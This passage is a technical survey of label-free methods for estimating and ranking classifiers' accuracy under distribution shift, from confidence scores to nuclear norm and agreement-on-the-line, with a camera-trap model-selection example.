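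Guillory and colleagues also found that a model's training affected how well their own score worked. They fitted the regression version on synthetic corruptions and tested it on natural shifts, where it improved on mean confidence for every model except one trained with both AugMix and DeepAugment, two methods that add heavily altered images to the training data. Such a model has already learned to cope with alterations, so the way its confidence responds to synthetic corruptions is probably a poor guide to other shifts.

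### How much of the success is source accuracy

The papers that introduced these scores tested them as estimates of accuracy. Guillory and colleagues studied 12 ImageNet models, from AlexNet to wide residual networks, on six natural shifts.

| Estimate of target accuracy | Mean absolute error, in points |
|---|---|
| Source accuracy, assuming no drop | 23 |
| Mean confidence | 9.2 |
| Difference of entropies, with regression | 7.5 |
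| Difference of confidences | 7.2 |
| Difference of confidences, with regression | 5.0 |

On the deliberately difficult ImageNet-A, even the regression version was off by 38.9 points.

Source accuracy ranks last in the table, with an error of 23 points, but most of that error is common to all the models. Each model's average drop in accuracy on the natural shifts was between 20 and 26 points. By the earlier bound on regret, choosing among these 12 models by source accuracy could therefore lose at most about 6 points of accuracy, averaged over those shifts.

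Garg and colleagues also kept the model fixed and varied the target. With temperature scaling, ATC based on negative entropy had an error of 0.80 points on natural ImageNet shifts, compared with 5.76 for the difference of confidences. ATC did much worse when the target contained subgroups absent from training, such as new breeds within a known class of animal. Its error on Living-17, one such dataset, was 11.39 points.

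These experiments cannot show how the scores rank a pool of models, and there is reason to suspect that much of any good ranking would come from source accuracy. Both scores can be written as source accuracy minus an estimated drop, which is the fall in mean confidence for the difference of confidences and the increase in the share of inputs below the threshold for ATC. Two models swap their source order only if their estimated drops differ by more than their source accuracies do. Under a mild shift the drops are small, so the ranking mostly stays the same.

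This can be checked against the results in *What Does Softmax Probability Tell Us about Classifiers Ranking* (Tu, Deng and colleagues, 2024), which ranks many models on one target at a time and includes source accuracy as a baseline. The table gives some of the paper's rank correlations with target accuracy.

| Target | Source accuracy | ATC | Mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.2 (newly collected) | 0.983 | 0.992 | 0.837 |
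| CINIC (same ten classes, other images) | 0.866 | 0.952 | 0.665 |
| CIFAR-10 with heavy noise | 0.641 | 0.219 | 0.051 |
| ImageNet-V2 (newly collected) | 0.954 | 0.994 | 0.711 |
| ImageNet-R (art and other renditions) | 0.452 | 0.950 | 0.829 |
| ObjectNet (objects in unusual positions) | 0.619 | 0.961 | 0.883 |
| Camelyon17 (tissue from another hospital) | −0.021 | −0.111 | 0.192 |

The first three rows use 65 networks trained on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10.2, ATC improves on source accuracy alone by only 0.009, and mean confidence, which does not use source accuracy, does much worse than both. On CINIC, ATC's improvement is 0.086. Under heavy noise, where Deng and colleagues also found ATC weak, it does much worse than source accuracy alone. The estimated accuracy drops there are probably large and reflect how noise changes each network's confidence more than how many errors the network makes.

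ATC looks far better on ImageNet-R and ObjectNet, where it outperforms source accuracy and so must add information beyond it. However, the ImageNet pool combines 173 models trained or fine-tuned on ImageNet with 89 vision-language models that classify images from text descriptions without training on ImageNet labels. Tu and colleagues show that source and target accuracy are related differently in the two groups, which makes source accuracy a weak baseline for the combined pool. ATC clearly helps when a pool is this mixed, but we cannot tell from the combined correlation how much it would add among the 173 ordinary classifiers.

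On Camelyon17, with 45 models and two classes, none of these scores is very useful. Source accuracy barely predicts target accuracy there, and Tu and colleagues suspect that the models rely on misleading cues. Their paper does not report regret. The next section covers a later comparison by Deng and colleagues of twelve output-based scores, including some that also use the spread of predictions over the classes.

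### Language models

For a multiple-choice question, a language model's confidence is the probability it assigns to its chosen option. For free text, researchers usually combine the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens (word pieces), and the result is not directly comparable to accuracy.

In *On the Evaluation of Capability Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, Hu, Wen and colleagues (2026) built AEBench, which compares 12 estimation methods on ten datasets. Their main experiments use a single model, Llama3-8B-Instruct. Averaging their results separately for the two kinds of task gives these mean absolute errors, in points, when the test data come from the same dataset as the labelled examples.

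| Method | Seven classification tasks | Three question-answering tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Mean confidence | 19.7 | 49.6 |
| Mean confidence after temperature scaling | 6.3 | 49.3 |
| ATC | 4.2 | 4.9 |
| Average score on the labelled examples | 3.7 | 3.0 |

Temperature scaling removes about two-thirds of the error on classification but almost none on question answering, where the score is built from token probabilities and success is measured by the share of the reference answer's words that the model produces. This suggests a narrower conclusion than that of Hu, Wen and colleagues, who conclude that temperature scaling cannot fix the model's overconfidence. ATC works on both tasks because it uses only the order of the scores. It still does slightly worse than the plain average on labelled examples, which is the equivalent of source accuracy and a strong baseline when nothing has shifted.

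AEBench also tests transfer between datasets and lists the method with the lowest error for each of 48 pairs. Linear regressions on features of the model's outputs or inputs were best on 20 pairs and ATC on 8, although the regressions came in several versions and so had more chances to win. For transfer from CosmosQA, a reading-comprehension dataset, to a summarisation task, even the best method was off by 24.9 points. These experiments all use the same model, so AEBench does not show whether confidence can pick the better of two language models.

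*NEX* (February 2026) does test that choice. Its candidates are made by averaging, in different proportions, the weights of two versions of a Qwen3 model, one tuned to answer directly and one tuned to reason at length. There are four families of about 20 candidates each. The experiment ranks the candidates within each family using 100 unlabelled problems, then measures their accuracy on five hard reasoning benchmarks, which gives 20 comparisons.

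The NEX score is based on which of the model's neurons become active as it writes. The method divides each answer into blocks of 32 tokens and counts the neurons that first activate in each block. A statistical model labels stretches with many new neurons as exploration and stretches with few as exploitation. A neuron that first activates during exploration gains credit if the following stretch reuses the new neurons more than is typical for that answer and activates fewer new ones. Otherwise, it loses credit. The score is the activity of neurons with positive credit divided by the total activity of neurons with positive or negative credit.

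| Score | Linear correlation with accuracy | Regret, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Mean log-probability | 0.074 | 8.96 |
| Answer length | 0.743 | 6.22 |
| Summed token entropy | 0.748 | 6.22 |
| NEX | 0.778 | 2.67 |

Mean log-probability, the measure most similar to mean confidence, was almost uninformative about accuracy. Candidates with higher total entropy, however, tended to be more accurate, the opposite of the pattern in image classification. Total entropy grows with answer length, and length alone predicted accuracy about as well.

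Summed entropy had nearly the same correlation as NEX but more than twice the regret, probably because accuracy rose with the amount of uncertain text only up to a point and then fell. A score that always increases with uncertainty will tend to rank a candidate past the peak first, even if it orders most of the others correctly. The number of exploration stretches had the same problem until NEX separated productive stretches from the rest.

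NEX's results were uneven, with an average regret of 0.90 points in the Qwen3-4B family and 5.70 in the family of 4-billion-parameter vision-language models. It needs access to a model's internal activity, which providers of closed models do not offer. Its scores are most meaningful within one family, so it could not be relied on to choose between a Qwen model and a Llama model, for example. The comparison also omits the obvious alternative of choosing the candidate with the highest accuracy on another labelled benchmark.

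## How predictions spread over the classes

Mean confidence doesn't measure which classes a model predicts. Suppose one of the conservation group's candidate models labels every photo from the new site "coyote" with 95% confidence. Its mean confidence is 95% whether the site is full of coyotes or has none. But if the group expects a mix of species, it can tell from the predictions alone that the model is probably failing.

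Deng, Suh and colleagues (2023), in *Confidence and Dispersity Speak*, trace this kind of collapse to a network's internal features. Under a shift, the features of many different inputs can bunch into a few clusters. If the new camera's photos are all dark and grainy, for example, a network may represent a fox and a deer in nearly the same way. It then gives every photo in the cluster the same class, with high confidence if the cluster lies well inside that class's region.

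They tested four networks on ImageNet-C, a set of 95 synthetically corrupted versions of the ImageNet validation images. For each network, the evenness of its predicted classes had a rank correlation above 0.95 with its accuracy across the 95 versions. Lu, Qin and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Out-of-Distribution Error via Optimal Transport*, found that on corrupted CIFAR images, the further a model's predicted class frequencies were from the true ones, the further its mean confidence was from its accuracy. Class spread could therefore be used to correct mean confidence where it is furthest from accuracy. But both experiments compare each model only with itself across test sets, so they do not show that spread can rank different models.

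### Measuring confidence and spread together

The simplest measure of class spread is marginal class entropy, or class entropy for short. Average a model's probabilities over all the target inputs to get one number m_k for each class k, then compute

−Σ_k m_k log m_k.

Class entropy is 0 if all the probability goes to one class and log K if it is spread evenly over K classes. It is a poor guide on its own, because a model that gives every photo a 50:50 split between fox and coyote scores as high as one that confidently labels half the photos fox and half coyote.

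Information maximisation subtracts the average entropy of the individual outputs from the class entropy. The score is high only if the model is confident about each input and its predictions are spread evenly over the classes. Researchers have used it since the early 1990s to train models without labels, and a candidate trained that way would score well partly because it was trained to maximise this score.

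The nuclear norm of the prediction matrix P measures confidence and spread together in a single number. P has one row per input and one column per class, and its nuclear norm is the sum of its singular values, which are the square roots of the eigenvalues of PᵀP. Deng, Suh and colleagues divide this sum by its largest possible value, √(min(n, K) · n) for n inputs and K classes, so that the score does not depend on the size of the test set.

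With four photos and two classes, the largest possible nuclear norm is √8, or 2.83. If a model assigns probability 1 to fox for two photos and to coyote for the other two, PᵀP has 2 and 2 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Both singular values of P are √2, so the nuclear norm is their sum, 2.83, and the score is 2.83/2.83 = 1. If the model assigns probability 1 to fox for all four photos, the diagonal holds 4 and 0, the singular values are 2 and 0, and the score is 2/2.83 = 0.707. If it assigns probability 0.5 to each class for every photo, every entry of PᵀP is 1, the singular values are 1.41 and 0, and the score is 0.5. Mean confidence in the three cases is 1, 1 and 0.5, so only the nuclear norm distinguishes the first two.

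SoftmaxCorr, from Tu and colleagues, starts from the same matrix, PᵀP, divided by n. Its diagonal entries show how often and how confidently the model predicts each class, and its other entries show how much the model splits probability between each pair of classes. The score is the cosine similarity between this matrix and a reference matrix with the expected class frequencies on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. In most of their experiments, Tu and colleagues estimate the expected frequencies by averaging a separate vision-language model's predictions over the target images.

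Tu and colleagues also tested the two ingredients of SoftmaxCorr separately. On CINIC, ranking by certainty alone gave a rank correlation of 0.643 and ranking by match to the expected frequencies gave 0.543, while SoftmaxCorr gave 0.821. SoftmaxCorr needs enough inputs, however. Its correlation fell to 0.596 with a random 1% of CINIC but was 0.838 with 5%.

### Confidence optimal transport

Confidence optimal transport (COT), the method of Lu and colleagues, assigns a class to every input while keeping the classes in fixed proportions. It chooses the assignment with the highest average probability for the assigned classes and uses that average as its estimate of accuracy.

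In the paper's terms, COT's estimated error is a Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into another. Here it moves from the model's outputs to definite labels, and the distance from an output to a label is one minus the probability the model gave that label. Mean confidence comes from the same calculation without the condition on label proportions, so COT's accuracy estimate can never be higher than mean confidence.

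The model that is certain of four foxes gave no probability to coyotes. If the assumed proportions are half and half, two of its photos have to be reassigned to coyotes, so the estimated error is 50%. This is exactly right if half the animals really are coyotes, because a model that only predicts "fox" must get half the photos wrong. More generally, when the true class frequencies are known, the mismatch between them and the predicted frequencies sets a minimum on the model's error.

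COT with thresholding (COTT) applies ATC's thresholding to these costs instead of to confidence. It estimates target error as the share of target inputs whose cost reaches the threshold. Both methods originally take the class proportions from the source. When the target data in Nonliving-26, an image dataset, contained subgroups absent from training, COTT was off by 10.46 points on average, compared with 16.56 for ATC with negative entropy and 31.37 for mean confidence. On CivilComments, where class frequencies differ between source and target, COTT was off by 4.68 points and mean confidence by 1.54. These results measure error in estimating a fixed model's accuracy and don't test how well the methods rank models.

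### MaNo, which does not measure spread

*MANO* (Xie, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) introduces MaNo, which also works on a matrix of outputs, usually softmax probabilities. MaNo raises every entry to the fourth power, averages the results, and takes the fourth root. If the model's outputs on the whole dataset are too uncertain by a fixed criterion, MaNo replaces the exponential in the softmax with the first three terms of its Taylor series, 1 + z + z²/2, to limit the effect of errors in the raw outputs z.

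MaNo uses the whole matrix but cannot detect a collapse. Xie and colleagues prove that it depends only on the average uncertainty of the individual outputs, which is the same whichever classes the model predicts. The table compares all these scores on the three small examples, using expected frequencies of one half for each class for SoftmaxCorr and COT, and ordinary softmax probabilities for MaNo.

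| Score | Two certain foxes, two certain coyotes | Four certain foxes | Four 50:50 splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean confidence | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| MaNo | 0.841 | 0.841 | 0.5 |
| Class entropy | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Information maximisation | 0.693 | 0 | 0 |
| Nuclear norm | 1 | 0.707 | 0.5 |
| SoftmaxCorr | 1 | 0.707 | 0.707 |
| COT estimate of accuracy | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

None of these scores can measure whether a model labeled the photos correctly. If a model calls every fox a coyote and every coyote a fox but makes no other mistakes, its prediction matrix has the same nuclear norm as a perfect model's, because swapping two columns of a matrix doesn't change its singular values.

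The nuclear norm also shares some of mean confidence's weaknesses. If a two-class model predicts both classes equally often and always with confidence c, its nuclear norm is c. Label smoothing or a change of temperature can therefore reorder two such models without changing any of their answers. The score helps when candidates differ in how far their predictions have collapsed onto one class. A model that splits its predictions evenly at 80% confidence scores 0.80, while one that gives every input the same label at 95% confidence scores 0.67.

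### Twelve scores compared

In October 2025, Deng and colleagues compared twelve scores on the ranking task. Their ImageNet pool had 180 networks trained or fine-tuned on ImageNet and 90 vision-language models, and their CIFAR-10 pool had 65 networks. A third group, labelled WILDS after a collection of datasets with natural shifts, included 45 models for Camelyon17, 66 for iWildCam and a set of public models for DomainNet, which shows the same kinds of object in different styles. The table gives the scores' average rank correlations with performance on the target, with signs set so that higher is better.

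| Score | What it measures | ImageNet (6 targets) | CIFAR-10 (4 targets) | WILDS (3 targets) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear norm | Both | 0.935 | 0.858 | 0.856 | 0.883 |
| COT | Both | 0.879 | 0.850 | 0.814 | 0.848 |
| SoftmaxCorr | Both | 0.949 | 0.886 | 0.701 | 0.845 |
| Class transport distance | Spread | 0.647 | 0.907 | 0.761 | 0.772 |
| ATC | Confidence | 0.942 | 0.788 | 0.551 | 0.760 |
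| Difference of confidences | Confidence | 0.935 | 0.753 | 0.547 | 0.746 |
| Information maximisation | Both | 0.796 | 0.815 | 0.421 | 0.677 |
| MaNo | Confidence | 0.801 | 0.623 | 0.576 | 0.667 |
| Mean confidence | Confidence | 0.809 | 0.592 | 0.567 | 0.656 |
| Negative entropy | Confidence | 0.665 | 0.553 | 0.523 | 0.580 |
| Class entropy | Spread | 0.485 | 0.836 | 0.266 | 0.529 |
| Average energy | Confidence | 0.290 | 0.442 | 0.398 | 0.377 |

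Class transport distance is the distance between the histogram of predicted classes and a reference histogram. Average energy is computed from the raw outputs before the softmax. The final column is the mean of the three group averages. The paper prints slightly higher figures for class transport distance and average energy, 0.781 and 0.416, which do not match its group averages.

The nuclear norm leads, but its advantage over ATC is concentrated in a few targets.

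| Target | Mean confidence | ATC | Class entropy | Information maximisation | Nuclear norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 with heavy noise | 0.049 | 0.220 | 0.810 | 0.839 | 0.939 |
| Camelyon17 | 0.192 | 0.111 | 0.581 | 0.618 | 0.772 |
| DomainNet | 0.598 | 0.706 | 0.632 | 0.834 | 0.919 |
| CINIC | 0.651 | 0.949 | 0.851 | 0.740 | 0.727 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.754 | 0.828 | −0.554 | 0.579 | 0.839 |
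| iWildCam | 0.912 | 0.835 | −0.415 | −0.190 | 0.876 |

ATC ranks the models better than the nuclear norm on seven of the thirteen targets. Excluding CIFAR-10 noise and Camelyon17, its average correlation is 0.921, against 0.899 for the nuclear norm. But the nuclear norm's correlation never falls below 0.727, while ATC's drops as low as 0.111. This is a good reason to prefer the nuclear norm when the kind of shift isn't known in advance.

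The noise in the noisy CIFAR-10 images probably makes the networks concentrate their predictions on a few classes, some more than others. Class entropy reaches 0.810 on these images without using the confidence of individual predictions, which suggests that the degree of concentration largely determines how the models rank. For ATC on Camelyon17, Tu and colleagues reported −0.111 and the 2025 study reports 0.111, so one of the two papers probably has a sign error. With either sign, ATC provides almost no information about the ranking on that dataset.

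MaNo's low position shows that a method can work for one model across test sets but not for many models on one test set. For a single ResNet-50 across the domains of DomainNet, Xie and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.950 for MaNo and 0.879 for the nuclear norm. When Deng and colleagues ranked different models on DomainNet, MaNo's correlation was 0.623 and the nuclear norm's was 0.919. One likely reason is that MaNo chooses its normalisation separately for each model, so two models' scores can be on different scales. Average energy, the weakest of the twelve, uses raw outputs, whose range varies between networks. Tu and colleagues suggest that this variation is why SoftmaxCorr stopped working when they computed it from raw outputs.

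The study does not include source accuracy as a baseline, but earlier figures from Tu and colleagues come from nearly the same ImageNet and CIFAR-10 pools. There, source accuracy ranked the models better than the nuclear norm on three targets: CIFAR-10.2 (0.983 against 0.885), CINIC (0.866 against 0.727) and ImageNet-V2 (0.954 against 0.939). The nuclear norm was far better under heavy noise and on Camelyon17, and much better on ImageNet-R and ObjectNet, where the mixed pool puts source accuracy at a disadvantage. For a mild shift and a pool of similar models, the group could therefore do better with the source accuracies it already has than with the nuclear norm.

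Deng and colleagues report weighted Kendall's correlation but not regret. By that measure, ATC is slightly ahead of the nuclear norm on ImageNet (0.916 against 0.901) and far behind it on the WILDS group (0.391 against 0.747). Deng, Gould and Zheng, who all worked on this study, had proposed the nuclear norm for estimating accuracy in 2023, so an independent replication would be more valuable than usual.

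### When the true classes are unbalanced

Rewarding even predictions is a mistake at a site like the one mentioned earlier, where nine animals in ten are deer. Suppose the rest are foxes. Candidate A identifies every animal correctly and with certainty. Candidate B is equally certain but calls half the animals deer and half foxes, so it can be right on at most 60% of them. When predictions are certain and there are at least as many inputs as classes, the nuclear norm simplifies to

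Σ_k √q_k / √K,

where q_k is the share of inputs the model assigns to class k. A scores (√0.9 + √0.1)/√2 = 0.894 and B scores 1. The group would choose B and lose at least 40 points.

| | Accuracy | Nuclear norm | COT estimate, assuming even classes | COT estimate, using true frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate A | 100% | 0.894 | 60% | 100% |
| Candidate B | At most 60% | 1 | 100% | 60% |

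Deng and colleagues tested this weakness by making long-tailed versions of ImageNet-C, in which class sizes fall exponentially from the most common class to the rarest. They evaluated one vision transformer and varied the ratio of the rarest class's size to the most common one's from 0.8 to 0.1. The scores that combine confidence and spread stayed close to the line fitted on balanced data at ratios of 0.4 and above, but became unreliable below that. The two spread-only scores did badly at every ratio. Mean confidence and the difference of confidences remained reliable even at 0.1.

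This test used one model. Only distortion that differs between candidates affects a ranking, and it disadvantages models like candidate A, whose predictions follow the true frequencies most closely.

ImageNet-A and iWildCam, which the study describes as imbalanced, give more direct evidence about ranking. On both, models with less even predictions tended to be better, so class entropy ranked the models partly backwards. Information maximisation also failed on iWildCam. The nuclear norm still worked on both datasets. However, mean confidence did better on iWildCam, the target most like the conservation group's, scoring 0.912 against the nuclear norm's 0.876. Performance on iWildCam is measured by macro-F1, which averages F1 over the species and so gives rare animals as much weight as common ones.

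Class transport distance reached 0.827 on iWildCam, which is surprising because it is supposed to reward even predictions, as class entropy does. The paper describes the score's reference distribution both as uniform and as the source label histogram. The result would make more sense if the calculation used the source histogram, because the score would then reward models for predicting common species often.

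To fix this, Deng and colleagues propose comparing the predictions with the target's real class frequencies, or an estimate of them, instead of an even distribution. In the deer example, giving COT the true frequencies restores the right order. A conservation group might know the rough frequencies from tracks or earlier surveys. Otherwise it has to estimate them from the unlabelled photos, and standard methods for this assume pure label shift, which can easily be false when the camera is new.

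SoftmaxCorr already includes a version of this remedy, with mixed results. On ObjectNet, which has unbalanced classes, Tu and colleagues found that it still ranked models well when a less accurate vision-language model estimated the class frequencies, and better when it used the true frequencies. In the 2025 study, it had the best correlation of the twelve scores on ImageNet-A, at 0.964, but only 0.619 on iWildCam. A general vision-language model may be poor at distinguishing the 182 classes in iWildCam's camera-trap photos, which would make its estimated frequencies wrong too.

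## Agreement and disagreement between models

The scores so far are computed from each candidate's outputs alone. Agreement, the share of inputs on which two models predict the same class, also needs no labels, but it depends on other models' predictions as well. The agreement between two candidates is the same for both, so it cannot be used on its own to rank them. Ranking them also requires at least a third model and an assumption about how the models' mistakes are related.

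### Recovering accuracies from agreement

Take a two-class task, fox or no fox, and two models with accuracies a and b. Suppose each model is equally accurate on both classes and, given the true label, their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b).

Multiplying out and rearranging gives

(2a − 1)(2b − 1) = 2 × agreement − 1.

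The quantity 2a − 1 is 0 for a model that guesses at random and 1 for a perfect one. Suppose the conservation group has three candidates and measures these agreements on the new photos:

| Pair | Agreement | 2 × agreement − 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 74% | 0.48 |
| A and C | 66% | 0.32 |
| B and C | 62% | 0.24 |

Multiplying the first two products and dividing by the third leaves only A's accuracy:

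(2a − 1)² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64.

So 2a − 1 is either 0.8 or −0.8. If it is 0.8, the accuracies of A, B and C are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. If it is −0.8, they are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and C is the best model instead of the worst. Both solutions produce the same agreements, because swapping the two true labels on every photo turns right answers into wrong ones without changing any prediction. The group can rule out the second solution only by assuming that most of its models beat chance.

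That is usually safe, but assuming independence is much less so, because candidates trained on the same photos tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose A is 90% accurate and makes mistakes independently of B and C, which are 70% accurate and are copies of each other. A agrees with each copy on 66% of photos, and the copies agree on 100%. The same calculation then estimates A's accuracy at 66% and the copies' at 100%, so the group would choose a copy and lose 20 points of accuracy.

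With four models, the independence assumption can be partly tested. If it holds, the product of the values for pairs AB and CD must equal the product for AC and BD and the product for AD and BC. But the test also passes if all four models follow the same shortcut and depart from it independently, in which case the method ranks them by how closely they follow the shortcut.

*Ranking and Combining Multiple Predictors without Labeled Data* (Parisi, Strino and colleagues, 2014) extended the idea to larger pools and to models that do better on one class than the other. It used the covariances between predictions to rank models by balanced accuracy, the mean of a model's accuracies on the two classes. Platanios and colleagues estimated error rates from agreement rates, and later added logical constraints between related classes. Jaffe and colleagues also used the covariance matrix, assuming that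 models err independently and beat chance.

### Two runs of the same network

In *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2022) trained the same network twice with different random seeds. On test data from the training distribution, the two runs disagreed with each other about as often as a single run was wrong. The researchers called this the generalisation disagreement equality.

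It follows from a kind of calibration. Imagine training the network many times and collecting the photos that 80% of the runs label fox and 20% label coyote. If the runs are calibrated as a group, 80% of these animals are foxes. A random run is then right with probability

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68,

and two random runs agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2², which is also 0.68. If only 60% of the animals are foxes, a random run is right with probability 0.56, but the runs still agree with probability 0.68.

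Kirsch and Gal (2022) objected in a reply to the paper that the equality is least reliable where people would most want to use it. In their experiments, calibration could get worse as disagreement increased, and checking calibration on new data requires labels. Results under shift support their objection. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, compared nine existing scores on 18 shifted test sets or groups of test sets. Estimates from the disagreement equality had the largest average error, 14.87 points, compared with 12.30 for mean confidence.

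To rank candidates this way, the group would train each one a second time and score it by how often the two runs agree. The bias of that score depends on how often the runs make the same mistake. A network that labels every photo "coyote" in both runs gets a perfect score. If A is 80% accurate and its runs agree on 82% of photos, it ranks below a candidate that is 75% accurate but whose runs agree on 90%.

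### Agreement-on-the-line

Another method uses the change in agreement between source and target. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller et al., 2021) found that when the source and target accuracies of many models are plotted against each other, the points often lie close to a straight line. They fit a line more closely after a probit transform (Φ⁻¹), the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function, which stretches differences near 0% and 100%. However, fitting this line requires target labels.

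In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) plotted source agreement against target agreement for pairs of neural networks. The agreements lay on a line when the models' source and target accuracies did, and not otherwise. When both were linear, the two lines had nearly the same slope and intercept.

| Target | Slope for accuracy | Slope for agreement | R² for accuracy | R² for agreement |
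|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.946 | 0.972 | 0.997 | 0.993 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 0.768 | 0.839 | 0.999 | 0.996 |
| fMoW (satellite images) | 0.952 | 0.954 | 0.998 | 0.995 |
| iWildCam | 0.700 | 0.411 | 0.738 | 0.424 |
| Camelyon17 | 0.373 | 0.381 | 0.263 | 0.226 |

This pattern has been observed but not proved. It does not follow from the disagreement equality, since it also holds for pairs of models with different architectures and for pairs of weak models. It seems specific to neural networks. For random forests, nearest-neighbour classifiers and other older methods, the agreement line had a different slope or intercept from the accuracy line.

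The simpler of the two estimators, ALine-S, has three steps:

1. Measure the agreement of every pair of candidates on source and target inputs.
2. Apply the probit transform and fit a line with slope a and intercept b to the agreements.
3. Put each candidate's source accuracy through that line: Φ⁻¹(target accuracy) = a × Φ⁻¹(source accuracy) + b.

ALine-S cannot improve on the ranking by source accuracy. It applies the same line to every model's source accuracy, and the probit transform preserves order, so a positive slope keeps the source ranking and a negative slope reverses it. Its estimates can therefore be close to the true accuracies, with an average error of only 1.17 points on CIFAR-10.1, without helping to choose a model any better than source accuracy does.

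The line can be used to check whether source accuracy is a good guide for choosing a model. Baek and colleagues suggest choosing the candidate with the highest source accuracy if the agreements lie on a line. On Camelyon17 the R² was 0.226, so a user without target labels could have told that source accuracy was a poor guide there, but not which model would be better. Even when R² is high, the candidate with the highest source accuracy may not be the best of the top few, especially if the pool also contains much weaker models.

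### The pairwise version

The second estimator, ALine-D, can change the ranking, because it also uses how far each pair lies from the line. Write s_i and t_i for the probits of model i's source and target accuracy, and r_ij for the height of pair i, j above the agreement line. ALine-D assumes that the average accuracy of the pair lies equally far above the accuracy line:

(t_i + t_j)/2 = a(s_i + s_j)/2 + b + r_ij.

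There is one such equation for each pair, and at least three models are needed to solve them. With more than three models there are more equations than unknowns, so the method finds the best fit by least squares. For a pool of n models the solution simplifies to

t_i = a s_i + b + r̄_i × 2(n − 1)/(n − 2),

where r̄_i is the average height of model i's pairs above the line. The first two terms are the ALine-S estimate. The last one raises a model that agrees with the others on the target more than its source agreement would predict.

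Suppose the pool has 20 models, the slope is 0.8 and the intercept is −0.3. Candidate A has 90% source accuracy and candidate B has 88%, so ALine-S estimates their target accuracies at 76.6% and 73.9%. If A's pairs lie 0.05 below the line on average and B's lie 0.05 above it, ALine-D changes the estimates to 73.2% and 77.2%, and B now ranks above A. The correction assumes that models that agree more with the rest of the pool are more likely to be right. If most candidates make the same new mistake at the target site, a candidate that avoids it moves down in the ranking.

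In the experiments of Baek and colleagues, the correction reduced the average error only slightly where the line fitted well, from 1.44 to 1.30 points on fMoW and from 2.08 to 2.06 on ImageNet-V2, so the ranking there was probably close to the source ranking. The reduction was larger where the line fitted badly, from 8.31 to 5.47 points on Camelyon17 and from 6.01 to 4.95 on iWildCam. It is unclear whether the correction also improved the ranking of the models, because the paper's rank correlation of 0.995 comes from following a single ResNet-18 across corrupted versions of CIFAR-10, which does not test the choice between models.

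### Models fine-tuned from the same foundation model

Many candidates today are foundation models (large models pretrained on broad data) fine-tuned briefly for one task. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) examines whether such models still differ enough for the method to work. It fine-tunes one base model many times, varying one source of randomness at a time: the starting weights of the final layer, the order of the training data, or the subset of data used.

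Only random starting weights reliably gave an agreement line that matched the accuracy line. With reordered data or data subsets, the agreement line was close to the diagonal, so the runs agreed nearly as often on the target as on the source. They were making the same mistakes, even though their accuracy had fallen. For final layers trained on top of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, ALine-D's average error on corrupted CIFAR-10 images was 14.64% of the true accuracy with random starting weights, 37.01% with reordered data and 35.85% with data subsets.

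The paper also found that, on language tasks, models fine-tuned from GPT-2, OPT and Llama 2 could follow a common line even though their pretraining data differed. Earlier work on images had found that models with the same source accuracy can differ in target accuracy because of their pretraining data. A group choosing between image models from several developers therefore has less reason to expect a common line or to trust the source ranking.

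### Comparing candidates with a reference model

Instead of comparing candidates with each other, the group can compare them all with one reference model. If the reference has accuracy r and its mistakes are independent of the candidates', the two-class formula gives

agreement(A, reference) − agreement(B, reference) = (2r − 1)(a − b).

A reference that beats chance therefore ranks the candidates correctly, apart from sampling noise, even if it is less accurate than all of them. But a weak reference makes the differences between candidates smaller. With r = 0.65, an 8-point lead in accuracy becomes a 2.4-point lead in agreement. The ranking goes wrong when the reference shares more mistakes with one candidate than with another, as might happen if the reference is CLIP and one candidate is a fine-tuned version of it.

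Most reference methods build a new reference for each candidate. In *Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021) train several networks on the source data and count a target input as a mistake if the ensemble's majority answer differs from the candidate's. They then train the ensemble a little further on those inputs, using the majority answers as labels, and repeat the process, usually for five rounds. The estimated accuracy is the share of target inputs not counted as mistakes by the end.

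This works if the ensemble is right wherever the candidate is right, and either right or divided wherever the candidate is wrong. A divided ensemble is useful because few of its members will make the same mistake as the candidate. On ten pairs of source and target data from iWildCam, an ensemble trained from different random starting weights estimated a ResNet-50's accuracy with an average error of 1.5 points, compared with 38.8 for mean confidence. Chen and colleagues also tried training the ensemble to represent source and target inputs similarly. For the standard networks they tested, this reduced the error on the other four groups of datasets but raised it to 3.5 points on iWildCam, where the classes are unbalanced and their frequencies change.

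The experiments measure how well the method estimates accuracy and finds individual errors, but they do not rank candidates. Self-training makes each ensemble disagree more with the candidate it evaluates, so each candidate's score comes from a different reference. A difference between two candidates' scores could therefore reflect how well each ensemble trained.

### Training a model to disagree

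Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, look for the worst case instead. They train a second classifier, the critic, to agree with the candidate on source inputs and disagree with it on target inputs. The disagreement discrepancy is the critic's rate of disagreement with the candidate on the target minus its rate on the source.

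The true labelling rule also disagrees with the candidate at some rate, and that rate is the candidate's error. The rule's own discrepancy is therefore the candidate's target error minus its source error. If the critic's discrepancy is at least as large, then

target error ≤ source error + critic's discrepancy,

plus a small allowance for sampling noise. For example, a candidate with 10% source error whose critic disagrees with it on 3% of old photos and 28% of new ones has a target error of at most 35%.

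An unrestricted critic could disagree on every new photo and make the bound useless, so Rosenfeld and Garg limit it to simple classifiers built on the candidate's own internal features or outputs. The bound then depends on assuming that the true labelling rule is no worse for the candidate than the best such critic. This nearly always held in their tests, but the group could not confirm it without labels.

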